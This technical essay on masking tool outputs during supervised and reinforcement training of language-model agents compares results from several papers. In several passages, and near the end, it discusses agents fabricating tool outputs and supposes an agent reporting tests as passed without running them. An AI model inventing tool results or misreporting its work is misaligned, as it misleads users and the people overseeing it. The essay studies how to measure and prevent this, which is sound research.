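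Inventing a user ID is a tool-call hallucination rather than a fabricated observation, but in both cases the model continues when it should have waited for someone else. ALFWorld has no customers, so in training the student only ever handed its turn over to the game. When Kong and colleagues added customer-service tasks and a teacher for them, the share of requests with a tool call in the same turn fell to 0.24 percent. A correct mask therefore isn't enough if the training tasks never require the model to wait for a user.

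Distillation can also make a model less likely to produce the turn-end token. In a training excerpt from Kong and colleagues, the teacher gave the turn-end token after one tool call only about a quarter of the probability the student gave it, so training made the token less likely there. A single token doesn't show how common this is, but a developer can measure how often it happens.

### Checks before and after training

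A trainer can print several transcripts with one token per line, showing each token's number, text and weight and keeping special tokens visible, then read the lines on both sides of each boundary between turns. This check is best done on the batches that reach the model, since padding can change the mask after an earlier check has passed. A program can then confirm that every turn the model wrote ends in a turn-end token with weight 1, and that the turn-end tokens for user and tool turns have weight 0.

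Leaving the turn-end tokens out of the loss lowers the number of tokens in it by only one per model turn, so counting tokens is not enough to detect the omission. A teacher-forced test is more sensitive if it reports the loss on turn-end tokens separately. If the model assigns a turn-end token a probability of 50 percent, the loss on that token is 0.69, which would be hard to notice in an average over all tokens.

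The free-running test should let the model write on after a call with the harness's stop rule switched off. NVIDIA's test script removes special tokens before it prints the output, so a developer who adapts it has to keep them in to see whether the model ended its turn. What matters is the token after the tag that closes the call:

- If it is the turn-end token, the model has passed, whatever it writes next, because a working harness would have stopped there.
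- Another call may be correct, since some formats allow several calls in one turn.
- If the model goes on to a response tag or a result, it has started to write the tool's turn itself.

The test needs many calls. Even if the model passes 300 times in a row, its true failure rate could be about 1 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, it has an 18 percent chance of running past the end of its turn at least once in 20 calls. The sample should include calls late in long transcripts, where the model may behave differently.

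Finally, the trainer should repeat the test with the stop rule on, using the serving program users will reach. A model that has learned its turn-end token can still keep generating past it if that program is set to stop at a different token. Verma recommends sending at least one real request through the whole system before release to confirm that the server can read the model's calls and run them.

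## Masking tool outputs in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes an unmasked tool output more or less probable depending on how well the attempt scored, whereas supervised fine-tuning always makes it more probable because it trains the model to imitate the text. Developers usually mask tool outputs in reinforcement learning too, and three research groups have tested what happens without the mask.

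### One question, four attempts

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine over Wikipedia. In one transcript, the model has to find the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. It searches for the perfume and receives a passage that names Britney Spears and mentions a scent of "golden Anjou pear". It then searches for Spears's birthplace and eventually answers McComb, Mississippi.

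Suppose GRPO makes four attempts at this question and only one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's average:

advantage = (score − average) / standard deviation

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, get +1.5 and −0.5.) Leaving out some safeguards described below, each token with weight 1 then contributes this much to the update:

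contribution = advantage × gradient of log p / n

Here p is the token's probability, n is the number of tokens in the attempt with weight 1, and the gradient is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the token more probable.

This makes sense for the model's own text. Searching for the perfume helped find the answer, so training makes that query more probable. Without a mask, the words "golden Anjou pear" in the retrieved passage also get +1.73, and they get −0.58 if another attempt retrieves the same passage but names the wrong town. The model didn't choose those words, and they had nothing to do with either result.

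The four advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on a passage would roughly cancel if every attempt retrieved it at the same point. But the attempts retrieve different passages and different amounts of text. If retrieved text makes up 70 percent of the successful attempt and 40 percent of each failed one, the upward push on it totals about 1.2 (1.73 × 0.7) and the downward push about 0.7 (3 × 0.58 × 0.4). Training then makes search results more probable overall, though it would make them less probable if the percentages were swapped.

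In theory, it is therefore unclear whether unmasked reinforcement learning will teach a model to write tool outputs. By contrast, ECHO adds a separate loss for predicting observations, which raises the probability of the real output regardless of the attempt's score.

### Text the model did not sample

When a model samples its own text, updates to words that didn't affect the score tend to cancel out over many attempts. For example, if the choice between two synonyms in a query doesn't affect the score, both appear in successful and failed attempts about as often as the model's probabilities imply, so the updates that make each synonym more likely are offset by those that make it less likely. A search engine doesn't choose words according to the model's probabilities, so updates to its text may not cancel.

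Downward pushes are a particular problem. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. The update changes the actual token's raw score in proportion to the advantage times (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. An upward push therefore fades as the model learns the token, from 99 percent of the advantage at a probability of 1 percent to 10 percent at a probability of 90 percent. A downward push grows stronger as the token becomes less probable. This does little harm to the model's own text, because the model soon stops writing the token and the pushes end. But the search engine keeps returning "Anjou" however low its probability falls, and every failed attempt that contains the word pushes it down again.

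Tokens from a tool also upset one of the safeguards in the update. Training often uses the same batch of attempts for more than one update, and after the first update the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. GRPO and PPO, a related method, correct for this with a probability ratio:

ratio = p under the current model / p under the model that made the attempt

If the model gave a query word a probability of 20 percent when it wrote the word and now gives it 22 percent, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.1. This ratio accounts for the current model being 10 percent more likely to write the word. A retrieved word would have appeared whatever probability the model gave it, so its ratio doesn't correct for any change in how often the word appears.

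The ratio can also become very large for such words. If the probability of "Anjou" rises from 0.01 to 0.03 percent, the ratio is 3, although the word is still very unlikely. Both methods limit the effect of large changes by clipping the ratio, and Jin and colleagues clip it to between 0.8 and 1.2. But clipping only stops a push once the token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. If "Anjou" belongs to a failed attempt and other updates have made it more probable, clipping doesn't apply, and the downward push is three times its normal size.

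A mask removes all of these effects if the program applies it everywhere. Jin and colleagues exclude retrieved tokens from the sum, the token count n, and the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. Their objective therefore doesn't directly change the model's predictions of search results or keep them from changing. Some programs compute a single ratio for a whole attempt and must exclude the tool's tokens from it. Otherwise, improbable words in a retrieved passage will rescale the update for the model's own query.

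The harness may also insert text that no tool returned. If a Search-R1 model writes neither a complete query nor an answer, the harness adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink.", which reads like the model's own reasoning. Jin and colleagues define their mask as 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for retrieved tokens, which doesn't cover this inserted text. It should get a 0, because the model didn't sample it. The token buffer that Hugging Face recommends would mask it automatically.

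### Training without the mask

Jin and colleagues trained models with and without the mask, and two other groups ran similar comparisons. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine during training with a second language model that writes the search results. *Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to combine web search, a browsing tool and a Python interpreter. Percentages in the table are the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

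| Study | Model | Method | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 30.3% | 26.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | REINFORCE | 36.07% | 34.53% |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO | Reward rose steadily | Reward fell to −1 |

Jin and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gave an answer a score of 1 if it exactly matched the reference. Each search returned three passages. The comparison used PPO, so the +1.73 and −0.58 from the worked example don't apply directly. PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected score at each point in an attempt. The advantage depends on how the actual score compares with that estimate, so it can vary from one token to the next. But training still changes how likely the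 model is to produce the text in an unmasked passage, even though the model didn't choose that text.

The 7B model did worse without the mask on all seven sets. Its accuracy fell most on two sets whose questions require combining several facts, from 43.2 to 30.4 percent on Bamboogle and from 43.3 to 32.5 percent on HotpotQA. The 3B model did slightly better without the mask on two sets, MuSiQue (5.3 against 4.9 percent) and Bamboogle (10.4 against 8.8 percent). Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the difference there is two answers.

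Other training choices moved the results by similar amounts. With the mask on, switching the 7B model from PPO to GRPO lowered its average from 43.1 to 35.0 percent, and retrieving one passage instead of three lowered it to 37.5 percent. Jin and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The 7B masking result is still fairly convincing because the gap is large and appears on every dataset, but the 3B result is weaker.

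The unmasked 7B model also did better than a version trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, which reached 27.6 percent accuracy. The unmasked model probably still searched and made some use of what it found. If it had replaced most searches with invented passages, its accuracy should have been closer to that of the model without search.

Sun and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They used REINFORCE, a simpler method that also weights each token by how well the attempt scored, and rewarded answers for the words they shared with the reference. During training, a fine-tuned 14B model wrote five short documents for each query, some useful and some deliberately unhelpful, but during testing the trained models used Google. Removing the mask lowered scores by 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points on five of the seven test sets and made no difference on MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

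The researchers call the decline significant but report no statistical test. Removing the mask lowered the average score by 1.5 points. The average fell by a similar amount, 1.2 points, when they kept half of the documents unhelpful throughout training instead of making the documents gradually worse. The reward during training also dropped when they removed the mask, which supports a real effect.

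The simulated search engine may explain part of the difference from Jin and colleagues' results. Its documents were only about 30 words each, so they made up less of each attempt, and text from one language model is probably easier for another to predict than an encyclopedia article. Both would make the unwanted training updates smaller. The model that wrote the documents also had the correct answer in its prompt, so without a mask, a successful attempt could make the agent more likely to generate documents that contain the answer.

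Dong and colleagues saw the worst failure. They fine-tuned their model on about 54,000 examples and then applied GRPO to about 10,000 harder questions, with eight attempts at each. A correct answer scored up to 1.1, a wrong answer in the right format scored 0, and an attempt in the wrong format scored −1. Without the mask, the average reward quickly fell to −1, so practically every attempt must have failed the format check, even though the model had learned the format in fine-tuning.

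GRPO cannot move the model out of this state, because when all eight attempts in a group score −1, they give no training signal. Dong and colleagues had also set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing pulled the model back towards its starting point.

The paper describes the behaviour of the model trained without masking as "persistent strategy hacking" but gives no example. Hacking usually means scoring well without doing the task, which doesn't fit a model that got the lowest possible score. The model may have broken the format by writing tool results itself. It may equally have left tags unclosed or repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

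Dong and colleagues contrast their result with *Agent Models* (2025), which they say found no such hacking in reinforcement learning with a single tool. They tentatively suggest that feedback from several tools makes training much less stable. The results from Search-R1 and ZeroSearch fit this explanation, since both used only search and lost accuracy without collapsing.

However, the setups differ in more than the number of tools. Neither Search-R1 nor ZeroSearch had a separate penalty for bad formatting, so a badly formatted attempt scored no worse than a wrong answer. Search-R1 also kept a small KL penalty and used PPO, which it found more stable than GRPO even with the mask on. Training Tool-Star with only its search engine and no mask would show whether the number of tools matters.

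### Memorised database rows

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, to turn questions into database queries in SQL. Before committing to a final query, the model can run a draft, look up statistics about a column, or search for stored values, so much of each transcript is raw database content. Kakkar and colleagues argue for masking this content because training on it would reward the model for memorising particular databases, in addition to corrupting the update with tokens the model never chose.

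In GRPO, this argument applies less to rows that all 16 attempts at a question return, because the updates to those rows' probabilities largely cancel. Rows that appear mostly in successful attempts become more probable, and these tend to be the rows that a correct query returns. Without a mask, the model would therefore be most likely to memorise the rows that contain answers.

ReToolSQL's checker runs the model's final query and compares the results, so the model can't answer with memorised rows instead of querying the database. Memorised rows could still affect how the model writes the query. A model that remembers the spelling "Calif." from a training database might filter for it in a new one without checking how that database spells the state. The 69 training databases are separate from the 11 evaluation databases, so remembered values would seldom help in the test and might do harm.

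The risk is greater for agents that report values directly, such as a customer's balance, because a memorised value might also be out of date. As in supervised fine-tuning, masking reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the model's answers repeat retrieved values.

### Accuracy and invented search results

The three comparisons measure reward, training stability and, in two cases, answer accuracy. They give good reason to mask observations in reinforcement learning, but they don't show whether masking reduces fabrication, because none of them counts how often a model writes a search result itself.

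The unmasked models may have been less accurate because they wrote worse queries, misread passages, broke the required format or stopped searching too early. They may also have invented passages, but the scores don't distinguish this from the other faults. Jin and colleagues counted valid searches while training the 7B model with the mask, and the number rose. The same count for the unmasked run would at least show whether that model stopped searching.

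Search-R1's harness would also have hidden some fabrication, because it stops generation as soon as the model closes its query, before the model can invent a result. A model can still skip the query, write a passage between the tags reserved for search results, and then answer. The harness would accept that answer, and if it was correct, training would reinforce the invented passage too.

Running the masked and unmasked versions of a model with the stop rule switched off would directly measure the difference in fabrication between them. The tester could also count the passages each version writes without any query under normal conditions. Jin and colleagues' 7B models would suit this test because both versions learned to answer questions and the gap between them is large. Testing a model that has collapsed, like the unmasked Tool-Star, would reveal little about fabrication in working agents.

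Some systems train the model to restate what a tool returned. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) masks the retrieved documents but asks the model to copy the relevant passages into a separate evidence section before it answers. This section counts toward the loss because the model writes it. To score the evidence, a different language model uses it to answer the question, and the reward depends on how well that answer matches the reference.

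Removing the evidence section and its rewards lowered performance on all seven question sets for both the 3B and 7B models. The prompt instructs the model to keep the original wording, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence matches the retrieved documents, so an invented sentence containing the right answer could receive the same reward as an accurate quotation.

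## Training agents to predict tool outputs on purpose

Masking excludes a large share of every transcript from training. Some researchers consider this a waste and train agents to predict tool outputs, either during fine-tuning or alongside reinforcement learning. Their agents often solve more tasks. But the loss also trains a model to write the kind of text found in fabricated tool outputs, and the researchers have published little about whether their agents then fabricate outputs.

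### Why prediction might help an agent act

If an agent runs `cd build` and then `ls`, a model predicting the listing has to track which directory the agent is in and which files earlier commands put there. The same parameters then choose the next command. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a model that has learned what its commands do should be better at choosing commands that repair an error or reveal something useful. Zhang and colleagues add that imitation alone can narrow a model to the single command its teacher chose and overwrite what it knew about the effects of other commands.

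A prediction loss also gives the model more to learn from. In Shrivastava and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15 percent of attempts solved the task, and with GRPO the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. But failed attempts still contain error messages, file listings and test reports, which the model can learn to predict.

### Unmasking outputs during fine-tuning

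Zhang and colleagues' method, ActObs, is ordinary fine-tuning with a loss weight of 1 on observation tokens as well as action tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one pass through their 50,000 terminal transcripts, which DeepSeek-V3.2 had generated. They then trained every model with the same 135 steps of GRPO on 2,392 other tasks. GRPO used the usual mask on observations, so any effect of the observation loss had to come from the fine-tuned model that GRPO started with.

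The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Loss in fine-tuning | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@16 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions only | 4.5% | 5.6% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions and observations | 4.4% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
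| Qwen3-8B | Actions only | 9.2% | 12.3% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions and observations | 7.9% | 11.0% | 22.5% | 27.0% |

The observation loss brought no clear benefit before GRPO. After GRPO, the smaller model did better with the loss on both measures, distinct tasks solved and reliability in a single attempt. The larger 8B model solved more distinct tasks with it (24 of the 89 instead of 21) but was less reliable in a single attempt. Someone who runs the 8B agent once per task would therefore be better off with the masked version, which is trained without the observation loss.

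These differences are modest. The standard errors are about 0.4 to 0.5 points for pass@1 and 1.2 to 1.4 points for pass@16, and they include only chance variation between attempts, not between training runs. The advantage also appeared on 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training data. The 4B model reached 13.9 percent with the observation loss and 9.7 percent without it, and the 8B model reached 14.2 percent with it and 12.7 percent without it.

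As Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and then 1, the 8B model's pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0 percent to 21.3, 22.5 and then 23.6 percent. Its pass@1 fell from 12.3 percent to 11.4 and then 11.0 percent.

Their explanation is that the observation loss keeps the agent's commands more varied. After GRPO, both kinds of agent predicted the start of a command with about equal certainty, but the ActObs agent was less certain about later parts, such as options and file paths. In one task, the agents had to start a virtual machine that needed more than its default 128 megabytes of memory. The ActObs agent tried a dozen launch commands with different settings until one with 1,024 megabytes worked. The other agents kept the default and failed.

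Randomness alone doesn't produce this benefit. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature of the masked 8B agent until its choices were equally uncertain, its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional task.

They also compared the gradients for predicting actions and observations on 256 held-out transcripts. At the start of fine-tuning, the two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Within 10 to 20 steps the similarity fell to about zero, so learning to imitate the teacher's commands no longer helped the model predict their results. By the end of action-only fine-tuning, the observation gradient was about 41 times as large as the action gradient, because the model had nearly finished learning the commands but still had a lot to learn about the terminal. This agrees with the earlier finding that masked training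 left the model worse than the base model at predicting output.

### Which outputs, and when

If predicting outputs teaches the model about its commands, it should help only when the outputs match the commands. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the 8B model on transcripts whose outputs came from other transcripts. Pass@1 after fine-tuning fell from 7.9 to 3.7 percent. The agent trained on mismatched outputs also repeated the same command after 76 percent of errors, compared with 52 percent for the ActObs agent.

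The result shows that mismatched outputs do harm, but not necessarily because the model learned false predictions. The swapped outputs apparently also remained in the context for later commands. If so, the model learned from a teacher whose commands were unrelated to the outputs shown before them, which could have taught it to ignore error messages.

Another control replaced the outputs with unrelated server logs of the same length and format. Pass@1 was 7.9 percent, the same as with the real outputs. Before GRPO, learning to predict the real outputs therefore gave the agent no measurable advantage over learning to predict unrelated text. The agent trained on swapped outputs was also about as uncertain in its commands as the ActObs agent, so a varied set of commands doesn't require correct predictions. The benefit of ActObs appears only after GRPO. Running GRPO from both controls would show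 whether that benefit requires correct predictions, but the published results don't include a GRPO run for either one.

The order of training also matters. A control trained first on observations alone and then on actions alone had no advantage over the masked model at 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues modelled this control on methods that teach prediction in a separate stage. They describe *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) as one such method. It collects new interactions, trains the model to predict their results, and only then uses imitation and reinforcement learning. The control reused the teacher's transcripts instead of collecting new interactions, so it doesn't test that method directly.

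Training on observations alone had reduced the 8B model's success rate to zero, but a following round of action-only training raised it to 8.3 percent. This ordinary imitation training was enough to replace whatever the model had been writing instead of usable commands.

### Adding a prediction loss to reinforcement learning

ECHO keeps the observation loss during reinforcement learning. Shrivastava and colleagues add it to the usual GRPO loss:

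total loss = GRPO loss on action tokens + λ × average loss on terminal output

The outputs come from the agent's own attempts, so they change as the agent learns to do new things. The extra term needs no additional attempts and almost no additional computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token in the transcript. The weight λ multiplies a separate average here, so a value of 0.05 isn't equivalent to 0.05 in ActObs.

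The researchers tried seven weights for the extra loss, from 0.001 to 0.2, and found that 0.01 to 0.05 was the useful range. Below that range, the loss had little reliable effect, and at 0.1 the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, the agents in some runs collapsed into behaviour that made the terminal output easy to predict but no longer helped with the task. The main text gives 0.05 as the weight for all reported experiments, although the appendix lists 0.02 for the runs that began from a fine-tuned model.

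The collapse differs from fabrication because the terminal really returned those outputs. A strong prediction loss may have damaged the parameters the agent uses to choose commands, leading to repetitive commands with repetitive outputs. This is more likely than the loss directly rewarding the agent for choosing dull commands, since the update takes the transcript as given and changes only how well the model predicts it.

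A model can quickly learn to predict very regular text, such as the standard warning the harness inserted when a command was badly formed. Within 60 training steps, the loss on these warnings fell from about 5.6 to below 0.05 per token, meaning that the typical probability the model assigned to each correct token rose from about 0.4 to 95 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore left the warnings out of the loss and trained only on the terminal's own output.

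The next table compares ECHO with GRPO alone on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3-8B after training on about 15,000 transcripts from a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

Each model attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, so the doubling for Qwen3-8B is an increase from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts. The researchers put the standard error at about 1.5 points, so this gain is uncertain. The gain for Qwen3-14B, from 23 to 48 successes, is more convincing. On 100 easier tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, ECHO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 54.9 to 63.7 percent. This result is clearer because the agent solves enough of these tasks to measure the change.

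ECHO hardly helped the fine-tuned model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with their own fine-tuned models. Starting from action-only fine-tuning, their 8B model reached a pass@1 of 9.6 percent with ECHO and 12.3 percent with plain GRPO, though its pass@16 was slightly higher with ECHO. Their 4B model reached a pass@1 of 5.9 percent with ECHO and 5.6 percent with GRPO. They trained for only 135 steps, compared with 500 in the original runs. Still, both groups' results suggest that ECHO helps most when a model has not yet learned from a stronger agent's transcripts.

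ECHO clearly taught the models to predict terminal output better. On transcripts from a larger model, Qwen3-8B's loss on terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token for tasks like those in training. On two less familiar sets of tasks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. Qwen3-14B's losses fell by similar amounts.

### Training on outputs alone

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their best 8B agent for another 100 steps without any reward. The agent attempted tasks and learned only to predict what the terminal returned. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on the familiar tasks. When the researchers removed attempts with badly formed tool calls from the training data, its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 points on a mixed set, but fell by 3.9 points on a set that required broader work with the shell. The gains are the largest seen during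 each run, so they may be somewhat inflated.

This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose models solved nothing after training on observations alone, but the two experiments started from very different models. The ECHO agent already predicted terminal output well, so the loss had little left to change, and the learning rate was a tenth of the peak rate in the ActObs experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained for a full round of 781 steps on another agent's transcripts, and their action-trained model had a large observation gradient at the start. A prediction loss alone therefore doesn't always destroy a model's ability to act, but it can when training is long and intense and includes no training on actions.

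Unless badly formed calls are removed, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, an agent that struggles with unfamiliar tasks mostly learns to predict parse errors and the results of unproductive loops.

### Outputs that nobody could predict

A shop's search results contain product codes, brand names and prices that no model can derive from the query. The standard cross-entropy loss gives these tokens the most weight because the model assigns them a low probability p, and the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a loss of 1 − p per token, whose gradient is proportional to p × (1 − p) and is therefore close to zero for very unlikely tokens. The method also stops training on a token once its probability exceeds 20 percent.

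| Probability of the real token | Push under the ordinary loss | Push under the clipped loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The clipped loss puts most of its weight on tokens that are possible but not yet likely under the model, and almost no weight on a random product code. In a sample of 1,000 of the least probable tokens from an online shop simulation, 81 percent were this kind of noise, and human reviewers judged only 0.2 percent essential to the task.

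Lu and colleagues add this loss to reinforcement learning and reduce its weight as the agent succeeds more often. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the success rate rose from 70.0 percent with GRPO alone to 77.9 percent on ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on WebShop, the shop simulation. The ordinary loss in the same set-up gave 68.5 and 57.2 percent, slightly below GRPO alone. Both drops are smaller than the spread between GRPO runs with different random seeds, so they are stronger evidence that the ordinary loss doesn't help than that it does harm.

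ECHO uses the ordinary loss successfully, but at a weight of 0.05. Lu and colleagues use a weight that starts near 1 when most attempts fail. The two losses have different scales, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but too much weight on observations may explain part of the difference in results.

Lu and colleagues saw the most striking gain with Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 4.0 to 62.2 percent in WebShop. With GRPO alone, this model rarely succeeded and so had almost nothing to learn from. The prediction loss gave it a training signal until it began to succeed. On search questions, where the tool outputs are retrieved passages, the gain over GRPO was only 0.9 points for both the 3B and the 7B model. The unmasked runs of Search-R1 lost accuracy, and the difference is probably that Lu and colleagues train the model to predict the passages whatever the attempt's score.

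The clipped loss could also reduce some unsupported claims. A model trained this way learns the layout of a shop page but gets little practice in reciting particular prices and codes. It would be less likely to state a memorised price that has since changed, though it could still make up a price.

### Do the gains depend on true outputs?

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether better prediction is what improves these agents. They used a different method from ActObs and ECHO, training Qwen2.5-7B to take a situation and an action, write some reasoning, and then predict the next observation. GRPO rewards the model for how closely its prediction matches the meaning of the real observation, and gives no reward for solving tasks.

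In one variant, the researchers scored each prediction against an observation from a different point in the data. In another, they gave a reward with a probability of one half, whatever the prediction was. They then had the models play ALFWorld with a list of the actions available at each step. A separate model judged how often each of them correctly predicted the effect of an action.

| Training | Correct predictions | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Steps without a valid action |
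|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 63.28% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 19.35% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.27% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 19.50% |

The model trained on mismatched observations predicted far worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. In a single attempt, the model trained on true observations scored only 2.75 points higher than the one trained on mismatched observations. Over 64 attempts, the model trained with random rewards did best. When the agents had to write their actions without a list, the model trained on true observations solved 8.95 percent of attempts, compared with 14.52 percent for the model trained on mismatched observations and 14.34 percent for the one trained with random rewards.

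Che and colleagues attribute much of the gain to changes in how the agents reason. All the trained models compared possible actions more often than the untrained one and spent fewer steps stuck in loops. The table suggests that part of the gain also has a simpler cause. The untrained model failed to carry out any action in nearly two thirds of its steps, and every kind of training reduced that share to a fifth or less.

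Lu and colleagues' controls gave the opposite result. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 70.0 percent with GRPO and 77.9 percent with correct pairs of actions and observations. Shuffling the pairs gave 72.2 percent, much closer to GRPO, and using random tokens as targets gave 69.8 percent. On WebShop, both controls were within 0.6 points of GRPO.

Different baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. Che and colleagues compared their models with one that had no agent training, so their gains include everything a model can learn from a round of reinforcement learning, such as keeping to a format. Lu and colleagues compared theirs with agents that had already learned this from task rewards, so there was less left to gain, and correct observations mattered for that remaining gain. The losses also differ. A score for overall similarity can reward a vague prediction more easily than a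 loss on every token of the real output can.

The audit shows that a higher success rate after prediction training is weak evidence that the agent has learned how its tools behave. It doesn't show that ActObs or ECHO would work equally well with false outputs. Shrivastava and colleagues report no run with mismatched outputs, so it is unclear how much of ECHO's gain depends on real outputs.

### Do these agents write tool outputs unasked?

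Training with a prediction loss makes a model able to fabricate tool outputs more convincingly. At the average losses that Shrivastava and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B on familiar tasks, the model's chance of writing a 50-token terminal output exactly as the terminal did would be about 1 in 2 million before training (e^−14.5) and about 3 percent after ECHO (e^−3.5). If the trained model wrote such outputs itself, about 97 in 100 would still contain an error, perhaps in a single file name or number that a reader could easily miss.

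Whether the model starts writing that text depends on how training treats the boundary between turns. In ActObs transcripts, the terminal's reply arrives as a new message that begins with "New Terminal Output:". Zhang and colleagues treat these words as the first tokens of the observation, which suggests that the message header before them was excluded from the loss. If so, the training teaches the model to continue a terminal message that the harness has opened, but not to open one.

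Lu and colleagues' method may be riskier in this respect. They append the next observation to the agent's action and train on both as one sequence. If the sequence includes the turn-end token, the effect should be the same as in ActObs. If it doesn't, the loss trains the model to write the environment's reply right after its action, at the point where a deployed agent should stop. Like Zhang and colleagues, they state that the deployed agent doesn't generate observations, but only a free-running test could confirm this.

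The main results of these papers don't include a count of tool outputs that the agents wrote themselves. The ActObs models that solved no tasks would probably provide the most direct evidence, but Zhang and colleagues don't report what these models wrote. Their detailed behaviour statistics, which include how often each model repeated a command, cover only 12 other models.

The paper's printed transcripts come from two successful attempts by an ActObs agent after GRPO. The agent's turns contain analysis and commands, and the terminal's replies are genuine. However, these attempts were selected, and the excerpts show only some fields of the agent's reply, so any text outside those fields would not appear.

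Harnesses can also hide invented outputs. The one that Shrivastava and colleagues used in training runs the first command in the agent's reply and returns the real output. If the agent wrote a command, an imagined result and a second command based on that result, the harness would run only the first command. This prevents the agent from acting on its own invention, but it also means that a habit of inventing outputs might do the agent little harm and not show up in its success rate.

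Some of the published figures allow a rough check. An agent that regularly added imagined outputs to its commands should write more tokens per turn. Dividing the average number of tokens by the average number of turns on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives these estimates:

| Starting model | Tokens per turn with GRPO | Tokens per turn with ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,780 | 1,530 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 530 | 920 |
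| Qwen3-14B | 2,260 | 1,830 |

Turns became shorter for the two models without fine-tuning, which suggests that they did not often fabricate tool outputs. For the fine-tuned model, turns became more than 70 percent longer. Fabrication could explain this, but longer reasoning or more commands per turn could explain it equally well. Finding out would require reading the transcripts, and the fine-tuned model's would be worth checking first.

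The audit puts an upper limit on how often a model wrote an observation instead of an action, which is a different form of the behaviour. Che and colleagues trained their models to write predicted observations when prompted, and the models could also have written them during play. For the model trained on true observations, this text replaced the action in at most 19.35 percent of steps, because the agent carried out a valid action in all the others. The share of steps without a valid action was practically the same with random rewards, so rewarding accurate predictions didn't noticeably increase these failures. The limit doesn't cover observations that a model adds after a valid action.

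An agent can also predict a result in its reasoning without fabricating it. In one ALFWorld transcript, the agent trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave would not work. It tried anyway, saw from the game's output that the apple was hot, and finished the task. The wrong prediction did no harm because the agent still waited for the real result. If it had told a user that the microwave was broken without trying it, it would have been making an unsupported claim.

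Some agents routinely predict tool outputs. Zhang and colleagues cite *Sample, Predict, then Proceed* (2025), a paper on tool use, as an example of work that uses predicted outcomes for self-verification. The harness for such an agent has to label predicted results clearly or remove them from the context. Otherwise, the agent may later mistake its own guess for a real tool output.

An agent that predicts well might also check less. ECHO reduced the average number of turns from 24.3 to 19.8 for Qwen3-8B and from 66.3 to 37.7 for the fine-tuned model. Shrivastava and colleagues see this as greater efficiency, and the agents did solve at least as many tasks. But an agent that expects its tests to pass could also save a turn by reporting success without running them. Terminal-Bench checks the state of the machine at the end, not whether the agent ran the tests it claims, so an agent that guessed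 correctly would still pass.

Zhang and colleagues' models would suit a free-running test, where no stop rule cuts a model off after its command, because they differ only in the loss weight on observations, which ranges from 0 to 2. A tester could count how often each model goes on to write "New Terminal Output:". If the observation loss causes agents to write the terminal's part, that rate should rise with the weight. The same count in the recorded attempts, where the stop rule was on, would show how much of this behavior the harness prevents.

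## Training text in which the model writes the tool result itself

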